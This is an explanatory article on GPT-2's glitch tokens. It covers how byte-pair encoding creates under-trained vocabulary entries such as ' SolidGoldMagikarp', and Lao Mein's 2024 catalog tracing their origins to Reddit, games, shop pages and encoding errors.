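# Lao Mein's catalog of GPT-2 glitch tokens

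## Tokenizers and the glitch tokens found in 2023

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave oddly. When asked to repeat the string, the model may return a different word, an excuse, or nothing. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, 2023) described more than a hundred of them in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many looked like stray text from the web (' SolidGoldMagikarp', 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline'), and nobody could find a source for some of them. In September 2024 Lao Mein, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, published *Glitch Token Catalog - (Almost) a Full Clear*, an attempt to find the origin of every token that the 2023 work had left unexplained.

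### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Language models compute with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, strings of characters that the model reads or writes as one unit. It then replaces each token with its token number, which is its position in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, often with the preceding space included, which is why ' SolidGoldMagikarp' begins with a space. Rarer words are split into several tokens. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts.

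Most developers choose the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of text and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever the pair occurs. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the procedure repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want.

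*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tokenizer for GPT-2 that starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so it can handle any string. Except for spaces, the tokenizer does not merge different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, because BPE otherwise created separate entries for 'dog.', 'dog!' and 'dog?'. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries, made up of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

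An invented example shows what the merging leaves behind. Suppose a text contains the username PaperWalrusFan 900 times, the short form WalrusFan 4 times and the plain word Walrus 300 times, and that earlier merges have already produced the pieces Paper, Wal, rus and Fan. The pair Wal + rus now occurs 1,204 times, rus + Fan 904 times and Paper + Wal 900 times. Leaving out the merges that happen elsewhere in the text in the meantime, the name comes together like this:

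| Pair joined | Occurrences of the pair | New token | Tokens standing in the text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wal + rus | 1,204 | Walrus | Walrus 1,204 |
| Walrus + Fan | 904 | WalrusFan | Walrus 300, WalrusFan 904 |
| Paper + WalrusFan | 900 | PaperWalrusFan | Walrus 300, WalrusFan 4, PaperWalrusFan 900 |

WalrusFan got its entry on the strength of 904 occurrences, and one merge later it has 4. It keeps the entry all the same, since plain BPE only ever adds tokens. Nor could the algorithm have skipped it, or some other half-built piece in its place: a merge joins two existing tokens, so the way to a long string always leads through shorter ones. GPT-2's vocabulary contains a real chain of this kind. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the companion post to the catalog, Lao Mein lists 'Nitrome' as token 42066, ' TheNitrome' as 42089 and ' TheNitromeFan', a Reddit username, as 42090. (GPT-2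 numbers its merged tokens in the order in which BPE created them.)

Ordinary words leave the same kind of leftover tokens. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that every occurrence of 'safeguar' in their training text had been merged into 'safeguard'. They found no such leftovers when they tested their system, and suggested undoing the merge if one appeared. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LiteToken* that leftovers now make up about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers, with examples such as ' includ' and ' tremend'.

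### Cutting new text

Building the vocabulary also produces a list of merges in the order BPE learned them. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tokenizer processes a new text by splitting it into bytes and applying the merges in that order. When PaperWalrusFan appears in a text, the merges therefore form Walrus, then WalrusFan, and finally a single token for the whole name. The model receives only the final tokens, so it receives WalrusFan only when somebody writes the short form or misspells the full name in a way that leaves WalrusFan intact.

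BPE splits a string according to the order in which it learned its merges, regardless of token length. For example, if it learned to join Fan + atic before Walrus + Fan, it splits WalrusFanatic into Walrus and Fanatic; if it learned them the other way round, it produces WalrusFan and atic. Sun and colleagues describe one detail in which OpenAI's tokenizing library, tiktoken, differs from the textbook procedure. It stores the token that each merge produced but not the two tokens that were merged, so it accepts any pair of tokens that together spell an entry in its vocabulary.

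All of this is settled before the model starts to learn. Training then fills in the embeddings, and the training text can differ from the text used to build the vocabulary. Developers even reuse one another's vocabularies. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from the tokenizer of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Radford and colleagues do not name the text they ran BPE on.

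If the walrus fan's 900 posts were in the text used to build the vocabulary, and the developers left that forum out of the training text, PaperWalrusFan would still be a token, but the model would have had almost no training on it. Such a token is called under-trained. An intermediate piece like WalrusFan can be under-trained even when both texts are the same.

### The discovery of ' SolidGoldMagikarp'

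Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident in the winter of 2022–23. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on a method that searches for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen output. The method depends on tokens with related meanings having embeddings that lie close together. To check this, they grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into clusters around central points called centroids, and looked up the token nearest to each centroid. The same few strings appeared in run after run, including ' TheNitromeFan', ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and 'cloneembedreportprint'. One would expect the nearest token to be typical of its cluster, but most of these strings did not belong to the clusters whose centroids they were nearest to.

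Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the smallest embeddings. A better guess was that the tokens lay near the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokens, ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is 0.06 from that point, while the average token is 1.0 away. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they confirmed the pattern for the smallest GPT-2 model, but found that in the largest, GPT2-xl, the anomalous tokens tend to be among the farthest from the centroid.

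Web searches turned up nothing substantial about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as "distribute" and ' TheNitromeFan' as "182". For systematic tests, they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and used twelve differently worded prompts to ask it to repeat each token.

They ran these tests at temperature 0. A language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary at every step, and the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

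Sometimes the model substituted another word, often one with a similar sound or theme. For example, ' Skydragon' could come back as "Dragons" or "STRONGHOLD". Sometimes it produced a different anomalous token. Often the reply was evasive ("I can't hear you"), and occasionally it was rude. When asked to repeat 'StreamerBot', the model answered "You're a jerk", but rerunning the prompt often produced a claim not to understand. The model responded to ' guiActiveUn' with "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. These responses varied even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that rounding errors in the computation determined which of several answers with almost equal probabilities the model produced.

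To find out how many such tokens there were, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat all 50,257 tokens. It repeated most of them, leaving a few thousand suspects, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. After this second test, 374 remained. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly bits of familiar words, such as 'bsite', which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and 'ysics', which it repeated as "physics". They admitted that the line between the two classes was a matter of judgement. The sweep also missed some tokens, and within days they had added 'uyomi' and 'aterasu', pieces of the names of two Japanese deities.

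### The three-shot repetition test

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, and simply asking them to repeat one of these tokens almost never worked. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore used a three-shot prompt, which gives three worked examples before the real task. The examples were 'Turntable', ' expectation' and '215', each followed by an arrow and an exact copy. The prompt ended with the token being tested and an arrow, and the model had to supply the copy. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

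| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The models copied nearly all of the nonsense strings, even though these are at least as odd as 'EStreamFrame', presumably because a nonsense string reaches the model as a series of short, familiar tokens. The problem is therefore the single token rather than the strange spelling. General ability does not explain the differences either, since GPT-J is much larger than GPT2-xl and copied every word and nonsense string correctly, but copied fewer than half as many of the anomalous tokens as GPT2-xl did. None of the three is a GPT-3 model, so these percentages are not success rates for the models that produced the insults.

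On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. The GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's testing page still misbehaved.

### The 2023 post on the tokens' origins

The first post appeared on 5 February, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index page, and a third, "SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology", followed on the day of the patch. In it, the two researchers tried to find out how these strings had got into the vocabulary, leaving aside why the tokens misbehave. They investigated a working list of 140 tokens using search engines, questions to the models and tips from readers.

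The usernames SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123 all belonged to prominent members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, and a leaderboard lists their names. The username davidjl123 is in the vocabulary only as ' davidjl', which fits GPT-2's rule against merging letters with digits.

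Another group came from online shops. The source code of a page selling a dress contained 'quickShip', 'isSpecialOrderable', 'inventoryQuantity', 'catentry' and all the pieces of 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline'. Shop software attaches these attributes to a product, and customers do not normally see them. A broken page on a different shopping site contained 'soType' and 'soDeliveryDate'.

Computer games accounted for much of the rest. The post attributed ten tokens to the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, several more to Minecraft logs, and ' Leilan', ' Mechdragon' and related tokens to Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Later that month a reader traced ' サーティワン' ("thirty-one") to a past Puzzle & Dragons promotion with Baskin-Robbins, the ice-cream chain known for its 31 flavours.

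The researchers could not fully explain some other tokens. They had no explanation for '?????-?????-' and expected ' practition' to stay a mystery. They could not find the exact string 'assetsadobe' anywhere online. They attributed 'natureconservancy' to the web address of a Canadian charity, but could not explain why it was so frequent. ' petertodd' and ' gmaxwell' matched the usernames of two Bitcoin developers, but it was again unclear why the names were common enough to become tokens.

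Even the solved cases rested on somewhat indirect evidence. A web page found in 2023 shows that people use a string in a certain setting, but not that the page, or anything like it, was in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, or how often the string appeared in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI had released neither text. Nineteen months later, Lao Mein investigated the tokens still unexplained by searching OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText.

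## How the catalog traced tokens to their sources

Lao Mein posted *Glitch Token Catalog* on 21 September 2024 and called it a "quick repository" of observations. Some entries quote a whole crash log, while others consist of a sentence and a guess. Lao Mein reports finding a source for every GPT-2 token that *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the 2023 post on token origins, left untraced, except '?????-' and '?????-?????-'.

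### Counting tokens in OpenWebText

OpenWebText contains about eight million web pages in 20,610 compressed files, an average of nearly 400 pages per file. Lao Mein ran GPT-2's tokenizer over the whole collection and recorded which tokens occurred in each file, then sorted the vocabulary by the number of files each token appeared in, starting with the rarest.

Lao Mein next searched the files for a rare token's string using regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and read the text around each match. An ordinary text search for a token like 'EStream' also finds longer tokens that contain it, such as 'EStreamFrame'. In such cases, Lao Mein searched the tokenized text instead.

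These are some of the results, with the origins that Lao Mein or the 2023 researchers proposed:

| Token | Token number | Files containing it | Proposed origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' SolidGoldMagikarp' | 43453 | 0 | Reddit username |
| ' davidjl' | 23282 | 0 | Reddit username |
| 'assetsadobe' | 41383 | 0 | Image addresses on nature.org |
| 'EStreamFrame' | 43177 | 0 | Programming library for Steam |
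| 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' | 40242 | 1 | Online shop |
| '?????-' | 25658 | 3 | Unknown |
| 'ÛÛ' | 48396 | 3 | Text art for pirated games |
| 'cffff' | 31727 | 156 | World of Warcraft colour codes |
| 'ーン' | 31708 | 635 | Japanese text, probably from a game |
| '.[' | 3693 | 20,604 | Wikipedia footnotes |

Many of the rarest tokens were already on the 2023 list. Lao Mein tested many of the rare tokens and reports that most behaved as glitch tokens, but gives no figures. The token '.[' in the last row is an exception to the pattern. It is on the list of glitch tokens but occurs in all but six of the files, mostly because Wikipedia puts footnote numbers in square brackets after full stops.

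A file count is a crude measure of frequency because it ignores repetition within a file, so a token confined to a few repetitive pages looks rarer in the table than it was in the text. The catalog gives 'ÛÛ' a count of 3 but lists 494, 155 and 494 beneath it. These are presumably the occurrences in each file, which would total 1,143. 'EngineDebug', part of a longer name in an error log from the game RimWorld, also has a count of 3, followed by 239, 63 and 1.

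The counts are also of tokens rather than strings, so a string can appear in the text without its token being counted. 'embedreportprint' has a count of 0, while 'cloneembedreportprint', which contains it, has a count of 2. As with WalrusFan inside PaperWalrusFan, the longer token is used instead of the shorter one. Both 'embedreportprint' and 'cloneembedreportprint' appear to come from Pastebin, a website where people share text. For another token, Lao Mein quotes a Pastebin page with 'rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint' above the shared text. This was evidently a row of buttons labelled raw, download, clone, embed, report and print, which lost its spaces when somebody converted the page to plain text. GPT-2 has a token for that whole row too, so neither of the shorter tokens appears on such a page.

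The username 'SolidGoldMagikarp' seems to be missing from OpenWebText altogether. The token ' SolidGoldMagikarp', which starts with a space, has a count of 0, but that count doesn't include mentions written with 'u/', Reddit's prefix for usernames. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein shows that the tokenizer splits the name into 'Solid' and 'GoldMagikarp' when it follows the slash. 'GoldMagikarp' also has a count of 0.

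### Tokens that need no source

Some of the rare entries are among the 256 single bytes that GPT-2's vocabulary starts from, and would be there whatever text OpenAI had used. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on the web, never uses 13 of the 256 values. Others stand for control characters, such as the one that rang a teleprinter's bell, which writers now seldom need. The catalog's frequency list displays tokens 188 to 221 as blanks or garbage because they include the bytes \x00 to \x09 and other control characters. Lao Mein was unsure how often these tokens appeared in GPT-2's training data.

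Tokens for single foreign letters must have a source in the text used to build the vocabulary. UTF-8 stores the Russian letter 'к' as two bytes and the Japanese 'ュ' as three, and BPE must have found those bytes together often enough to merge them. The Japanese comma and full stop are also single tokens. But the full-width comma used in Chinese takes three tokens in GPT-2, one for each byte, although it is among the most common marks in Chinese writing. Lao Mein concludes that OpenAI almost certainly excluded Chinese text on purpose when it built the vocabulary, which goes further than the evidence supports. Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages from WebText in general, and if the text for the vocabulary went through the same filter, a few sources of Japanese that got past it could have produced the difference.

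### Prompting GPT-2 with a single token

A token that occurs in no file has no surrounding text to read. Lao Mein's second method was to prompt GPT-2 with only the token and read the continuation. If the token had appeared in one kind of text during training, GPT-2 should continue with that kind of text.

The best example is 'assetsadobe', which has a count of 0 in OpenWebText. Rumbelow and Watkins had been unable to find the exact string online. When Lao Mein prompted GPT-2 with it, the model always continued with the rest of an image address, including the folders 'tnc/nature/en/photos'. The letters TNC suggest The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, and a Google search showed that the string was common on the charity's site, nature.org. Lao Mein thinks the same site probably supplied 'natureconservancy'. The nature.org explanation is better than the Canadian web address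 proposed in 2023 because it accounts for both tokens and for GPT-2's continuation.

'EStreamFrame' and 'EStream' also have counts of 0. GPT-2 always continued 'EStream' as 'EStreamControl', and one continuation looked like a log of video frames with times in milliseconds. Lao Mein found the names in the enums module of a Python library for Steam, the online games shop.

The method worked less cleanly for 'cffffcc', which also had a count of 0. GPT-2 almost always added '00', making 'cffffcc00', which turns text yellow in World of Warcraft. (The 'c' marks a colour, the first 'ff' makes it opaque, and 'ffcc00' is the shade.) Lao Mein found the shorter 'cffff', which occurs in 156 files, in chat logs and auction listings from the game, so the identification looks sound. The text that followed the code was less reliable. Lao Mein compares it to commands for Warcraft and the related game DOTA,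 but two of the four continuations in the catalog are about a "Level 1 - 100 Hat", and one lists the hat as not tradable or marketable. That looks more like an item listing from some other game, so GPT-2 had apparently learned how the colour code ended but made up the text after it.

### Game files and logs

Games supplied so many tokens because game software writes the same strings over and over. For example, Lao Mein found ' UCHIJ' only as part of 'UCHIJAAAA', in Minecraft crash reports. 'UCHIJAAAA' records the stages a mod (an add-on made by players) went through as the game started. According to a key in the crash report in the catalog, U means that a mod is unloaded, C constructed, H pre-initialized, I initialized, J post-initialized and A available. Lao Mein describes ' UCHIJ' less exactly, as part of the names of mod packs. The report has a line for every mod, each beginning with this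 record, and this player had 170 mods, so a single crash could put the string into the text 170 times. The token probably stops at J because the number of A's differs between crash reports.

The Kerbal Space Program tokens identified in 2023 have a similar explanation. The game saves a spacecraft as a list of parts, and repeats settings such as 'attRot' and 'guiActiveUnfocused' for one part after another. Commands like 'SetTextColor' and 'SetFontSize' are common in code, but Lao Mein found that their largest source in OpenWebText was a file for the game Path of Exile. The quoted text is an item filter, a list of rules for colouring the labels of objects that monsters drop, though Lao Mein calls it a cheat script. Nearly every rule sets a colour and a font size.

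### Usernames and shop pages

The catalog adds little on the Reddit usernames, which *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had already traced to the counting forum r/counting. The number of posts there makes this explanation plausible. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that davidjl123 posted 163,477 times, more than any other member. If the copied threads included the author's name with each post, the name would have appeared more often than many English words.

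The explanation of the shop tokens also rests mainly on the 2023 work. 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' appears in a single OpenWebText file. This partly confirms that the string could get into a collection of this kind, but it would have had to appear on far more than one such page to become a token.

### Japanese text

Short Japanese tokens are harder to trace to one source. 'ーン' is a common ending in English words written in Japanese, and one of the examples Lao Mein found was ブロックチェーン, "blockchain", in an article about banks working with the cryptocurrency company Ripple. But when Lao Mein prompted GPT-2 with 'ーン' alone, the model mostly produced text about Puzzle & Dragons, the mobile game that ' Leilan' and ' Mechdragon' come from. Lao Mein's best guess is that 'ーン' comes from the game too.

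The two results need not conflict. BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, whatever its source, so banking news and a game could both have contributed. The source of 'ュ' is similarly unclear. It occurs in 1,338 files, and Lao Mein places it both in the Japanese word for "preview", on posts from the discussion site 2ch, and in the name of a place in Puzzle & Dragons. A single origin is almost certain for a string as long as 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' but unlikely for one character.

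### Encoding errors and the 64-character token

The strongest case in the catalog is the string 'ÃÂ', a well-known sign of a text-encoding error. GPT-2 has tokens for repeated 'ÃÂ' that double in length up to 64 characters (token 35496). UTF-8 stores an accented letter as two bytes. If a program reads the text in an older encoding, in which each byte is one character, it displays two characters instead of one. If it then saves them as UTF-8 and another program repeats the error, the two become four. A few more rounds turn one letter into a long run of garbage.

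Lao Mein wanted to know why runs of 64 characters were common enough to become a token, and traced them to old comments on archive.org, the Internet Archive's site. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that the 64-character token occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always in text from that site. One page has 200,000 characters of these runs. Other sites have shorter runs, but Lao Mein found no token of 16 or more characters on them.

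The doubling follows from how BPE works. In a run of thousands of identical units, the most frequent pair is two of those units side by side. BPE merges them into a double unit, and the most frequent pair is then two double units. A few dozen damaged pages were enough for this to continue up to 64 characters, so a tiny part of the web can add a token to the vocabulary.

'ÛÛ' comes from another mix-up of encodings. On old DOS computers, the byte that now stands for 'Û' displayed a solid block, which people used to draw pictures. Groups that distribute pirated games still put such pictures at the top of their announcements. Lao Mein found the token in one of these announcements, where the picture had turned into hundreds of accented capitals.

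Long runs of backslashes appeared on Bitcoin Magazine's website, in the middle of words like "that's" and "let's". Software often puts a backslash before an apostrophe to mark it as part of the text. If the software processes the same text again, it also adds a backslash before each existing one, so the run roughly doubles with every pass.

### What a match in OpenWebText can prove

OpenWebText is a recreation of WebText, the dataset on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and it also differs from the text on which OpenAI ran BPE. It follows OpenAI's published recipe, but its pages were downloaded at a different time and their text was extracted with different software. One extraction program may remove shop attributes and button labels that another leaves in.

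A string must be frequent in the text used for BPE to become a token, yet ' SolidGoldMagikarp', 'EStreamFrame' and 'assetsadobe' occur nowhere in OpenWebText. OpenWebText therefore does not reproduce the text that gave GPT-2 these tokens. A count of 0 also does not mean that a token was absent from GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 continued 'assetsadobe' with the right folders on a charity's website, which it could hardly have done if the address had not been in that data.

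A high count can also mislead. The token `\-` (number 41441), a backslash followed by a hyphen, occurs in 645 files. Lao Mein at first found only a block of puzzling code in the middle of unrelated articles, wondered whether it had to do with mobile devices, and listed the token as unknown. In August 2026 Lao Mein removed the entry after learning that the code was malware. Attackers had inserted it into other people's websites to detect visitors on phones and send them to pages with fake prizes. The code recognized phones by comparing each visitor's device with a long list of patterns, such as `ac(er|oo|s\-)`, which matches "acer", "acoo" and "acs-". The backslash tells the program to treat the hyphen as an ordinary character.

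The malware explains very well why `\-` occurs in OpenWebText, but it is less certain that it explains why the token exists. Lao Mein dates the wave of infections to around 2019 and says both WebText and OpenWebText were collected then. But OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Radford and colleagues state that their WebText had no links from after December 2017. An infection that began in 2019 came too late to affect the vocabulary. Either the malware was already widespread before then, or `\-` entered the vocabulary through other code, since programmers use it in many harmless patterns.

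The evidence for the source of the 'ÃÂ' tokens is stronger, because the runs are long, they occur thousands of times, and OpenWebText has no competing source for them. Lao Mein concluded that archive.org was probably the only reason for the longest tokens. This is still an inference from one collection to another, but it could be wrong only by a strange coincidence.

### The two unexplained tokens

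The token '?????-' occurs in three files and '?????-?????-' in none. Lao Mein found a context for the first in an Indian news article from October 2017, which quoted Hindi tweets by the politician Lalu Prasad Yadav with each character turned into a question mark. Software commonly does this when it cannot represent a character, so a five-character Hindi word followed by a hyphen becomes '?????-'.

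Three such accidents cannot account for the token. BPE joins the most frequent pair first, so '?????-', at number 25658, must have been at least as frequent when BPE created it as each of the roughly 24,600 tokens created later, including ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. The double form is even harder to explain as damaged Hindi, because it would require two consecutive words of exactly five characters, each followed by a hyphen, to appear repeatedly. A fixed pattern that a program printed in large numbers, perhaps a placeholder for a code or serial number, would fit better, but nobody has found one.

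Prompting GPT-2 did not help either. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* shows continuations of '?????-' that include the opening of a story, a sentence about criminal law, winking faces made of punctuation, and columns of hyphens. They have no subject in common, whereas 'assetsadobe' led to the same image address every time. Lao Mein adds that almost no other glitch token produces such disordered text when it is the whole prompt. The catalog's entry for the pair ends with a request for help, which was still there after the August 2026 edit.

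## Word fragments and what token numbers reveal

On 20 September 2024, the day before the catalog appeared, Lao Mein published *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*. It started from ' practition', a token on the 2023 list that is not a word and does not look like a username or part of any shop software. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had predicted that it would probably remain a mystery, and Lao Mein took this as a personal challenge.

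### The case of ' practition'

The token ' practition' occurs in 13 OpenWebText files, ' practitioner' in 9,942 and ' practitioners' in 14,646. All three are also tokens in cl100k_base, OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in o200k_base, its tokenizer for GPT-4o. Lao Mein concluded that no quirk of GPT-2's training data could be responsible.

Of the 13 matches, six are rare verb forms ("practitioning", "practitioned"), two of them in copies of the same scientific abstract. Five are misspellings, such as "practitionner" and "practitioneer". In the other two, a hyphen or a stray space breaks up the word "practitioners". When the usual word is spelled correctly, the tokenizer uses one of the longer tokens instead.

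Lao Mein found other fragments like this. After readers pointed to byte-pair encoding (BPE) as the cause, Lao Mein named these leftovers of merging "BPE subtoken artifacts."

| Fragment | Token number | Files | A longer token containing it | Files | Acts as a glitch token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ' practition' | 17629 | 13 | ' practitioner' (32110) | 9,942 | Yes |
| 'ortunately' | 4690 | 14 | 'fortunately' (6668) | 4,329 | Yes |
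| ' volunte' | 7105 | 34 | ' volunteer' (13904) | 20,037 | Mostly not |
| ' behavi' | 6598 | 65 | ' behaviour' (9172) | 20,497 | Mostly not |

This class of tokens was less new than the post's title suggests. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes the same thing using the example 'Kentuc', a leftover of 'Kentucky'. *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) calls such pieces scaffold tokens and proposes a way to remove them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, had already used ' TheNitrome' as an example of an under-trained fragment in GPT-2. Lao Mein added the solution to ' practition' and a way to spot some fragments by their token numbers.

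### How rare is rare enough?

Lao Mein suggests that some tokens start to glitch when they occur in fewer than about 15 files. This threshold rests mainly on the four fragments in the table. Two occur in just under 15 files and two in well over 15. Nothing in the table falls between 14 and 34, so a threshold of 20 or 30 would fit equally well. Lao Mein gives no prompts or success rates for the four fragments.

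As a general rule, the limit fails. ' petertodd' occurs in 29 files and its fragment 'ertodd' in 125, yet Lao Mein counts both among the best-known glitch tokens. (The tests that made ' petertodd' famous used GPT-3 models, however, and a different model may have a different limit.)

Still, how often a fragment appears on its own probably matters more than how completely longer tokens absorb it. Sun and colleagues measure absorption by dividing a token's occurrences in the finished text by its total occurrences, both alone and inside the tokens built from it. A rough version of this ratio, using the file counts, is about 0.05% for ' practition', or 13 / (13 + 9,942 + 14,646). It is also about 0.05% for ' volunte', counting ' volunteer', ' volunteers', ' volunteered' and ' volunteering'. Longer tokens have absorbed both fragments almost completely, but only ' practition' reliably causes trouble.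 GPT-2 also had fewer chances to learn it, if OpenWebText is a fair guide.

### Why 'practitionerr' splits where it does

One of the 13 matches puzzled Lao Mein. A web page has "practitionerr", with a second r at the end, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into ' practition' and 'err'. Lao Mein had expected ' practitioner' and 'r', assuming that the tokenizer always takes the longest token it can. Some tokenizers do work that way, including WordPiece, which many BERT-family models use.

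GPT-2's tokenizer instead applies its merges in the order BPE learned them. Raschka, in *BPE From Scratch*, a programming tutorial, gives code for this. For "practitionerr" it goes as follows:

1. The letters e and r join early, because 'er' is one of the commonest pairs in English.
2. The tokenizer joins 'er' to the last r, which makes 'err', token 8056. The front of the word has not yet come together.
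3. The pieces at the front form ' practition', token 17629.
4. To make ' practitioner', token 32110, the tokenizer would need ' practition' followed by 'er'. But the 'er' is now part of 'err', and the tokenizer never undoes a merge. No merge joins ' practition' to 'err', so it stops.

In a correctly spelled "practitioner", the 'er' isn't joined to the rest of the word until the last merge, so one extra letter at the end is enough to expose an intermediate fragment. Sun and colleagues give a similar example from newer tokenizers, in which "assembly" is a single token but the misspelling "asssembly" splits into 'ass' and the rare fragment 'sembly'.

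### What the order of merges shows

BPE always merges the most frequent pair of tokens available, and a new pair cannot occur more often than the tokens in it. As token numbers rise, the count at which BPE creates each token therefore stays the same or falls.

Suppose a fragment occurred c₁ times when BPE created it, and the longer token made from it, its parent, occurred c₂ times. If the parent contains the fragment once, c₁ − c₂ occurrences of the fragment remain outside it. For the invented username PaperWalrusFan, 904 − 900 = 4 occurrences of WalrusFan remained. Every merge between the fragment and its parent must have had a count between c₁ and c₂. Late in the vocabulary, counts fall very slowly from one merge to the next, so if the two have neighbouring token numbers, c₁ and c₂ were almost equal and hardly any occurrences of the fragment remained outside the parent.

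' TheNitrome' (42089) comes directly before ' TheNitromeFan' (42090), so it evidently almost always appeared as the start of the full username. 'Nitrome' is 23 places earlier. Lao Mein attributes the gap to Nitrome also being a video game developer, whose name appears elsewhere. In OpenWebText, 'Nitrome' appears in 8 files and the two longer tokens appear in none.

The online shop tokens show the same pattern:

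| Token | Token number | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 'oreAnd' | 40219 | 3 |
| 'oreAndOnline' | 40240 | 0 |
| 'InstoreAndOnline' | 40241 | 0 |
| 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' | 40242 | 1 |

The last three were created one after another, so the two shorter ones rarely occurred outside the longest. 'oreAnd' comes 21 places before 'oreAndOnline', so Lao Mein inferred that it must sometimes have been part of other strings. The three files contain such cases. One has function names containing 'IgnoreAndReturn', from a tool for testing C programs, another has 'RestoreAndExit' in program code, and the last has a rap lyric in which a missing space produces 'NoreAnd'.

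Sun and colleagues found a similar pair in the tokenizer of Qwen, a family of Chinese models. The idiom 莫名其妙 ("baffling") is token 115135, and its first three characters, which Chinese writers never use without the fourth, are token 115134.

### Fragments that the numbers do not expose

This method would have missed ' practition'. Its nearest parent, ' practitioners', is at 24068, 6,439 places later. Nearly all occurrences of ' practition' were divided between the singular and the plural, so the fragment rarely appeared on its own, but neither parent came close to it in frequency. A fragment shared by several common words can be as rare as ' TheNitrome' and still have a number far from any of theirs.

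Such a fragment can be recognized because it is much too rare for its token number. Lao Mein lists eight complete forms of "behave" and "behavior", from ' behavior' at 4069 to 'behavior' without a space at 46571. The number of files containing each form falls steadily as the token numbers rise, from 20,609 to 7,295. ' behavi', at 6598, should therefore be in about 20,000 files, but it is in 65. BPE had already created ' behavior', so ' behavi' was more likely a step towards the British spelling. This comparison requires a large body of text, whereas Lao Mein's method is appealing because it needs only the vocabulary.

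Tokens added early to the vocabulary can also be glitch tokens. 'ortunately', for example, was among the first 5,000. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for program code, also reports under-trained tokens within the first 5,000 merges, such as 'FHIR' and 'PHPFHIR', which come from a single project. Other under-trained tokens in the same tokenizer, including 'verride' and 'urrent', occur in many projects. These are parts of ordinary programming words, so looking for an unusual source would not help find them.

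### Neighbours from the same source

Lao Mein also used token numbers to guess where a string came from. The token 'natureconservancy' is number 41380, and 'assetsadobe' is 41382 in the companion post and 41383 in the catalog. If two strings each occur once in the same repeated piece of text, such as the address of an image, they have the same count, so BPE creates them at about the same time.

The reverse inference, from close token numbers to a shared source, is much less reliable because most neighbouring tokens just happened to be about equally frequent. For 'assetsadobe', GPT-2's continuations are better evidence of its source, and the close numbers mainly make it more likely that 'natureconservancy' also came from nature.org.

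Lao Mein's other example is weaker. The tokens numbered near ' TheNitromeFan' and 'GoldMagikarp' (42202) include '411', ' 412', ' fundamentalist', ' Racial' and 'Mario', which Lao Mein reads as signs of Reddit, with its political arguments and counting forum. But GPT-2 has tokens for many three-digit numbers, and words like these could appear almost anywhere in an English vocabulary. Prompting GPT-2 with the two usernames was also inconclusive. It continued them with chatty first-person remarks, some mentioning a subreddit, but Lao Mein never got it to count. Members of r/counting wrote little except numbers, so this suggests that GPT-2's training data included few or none of their threads.

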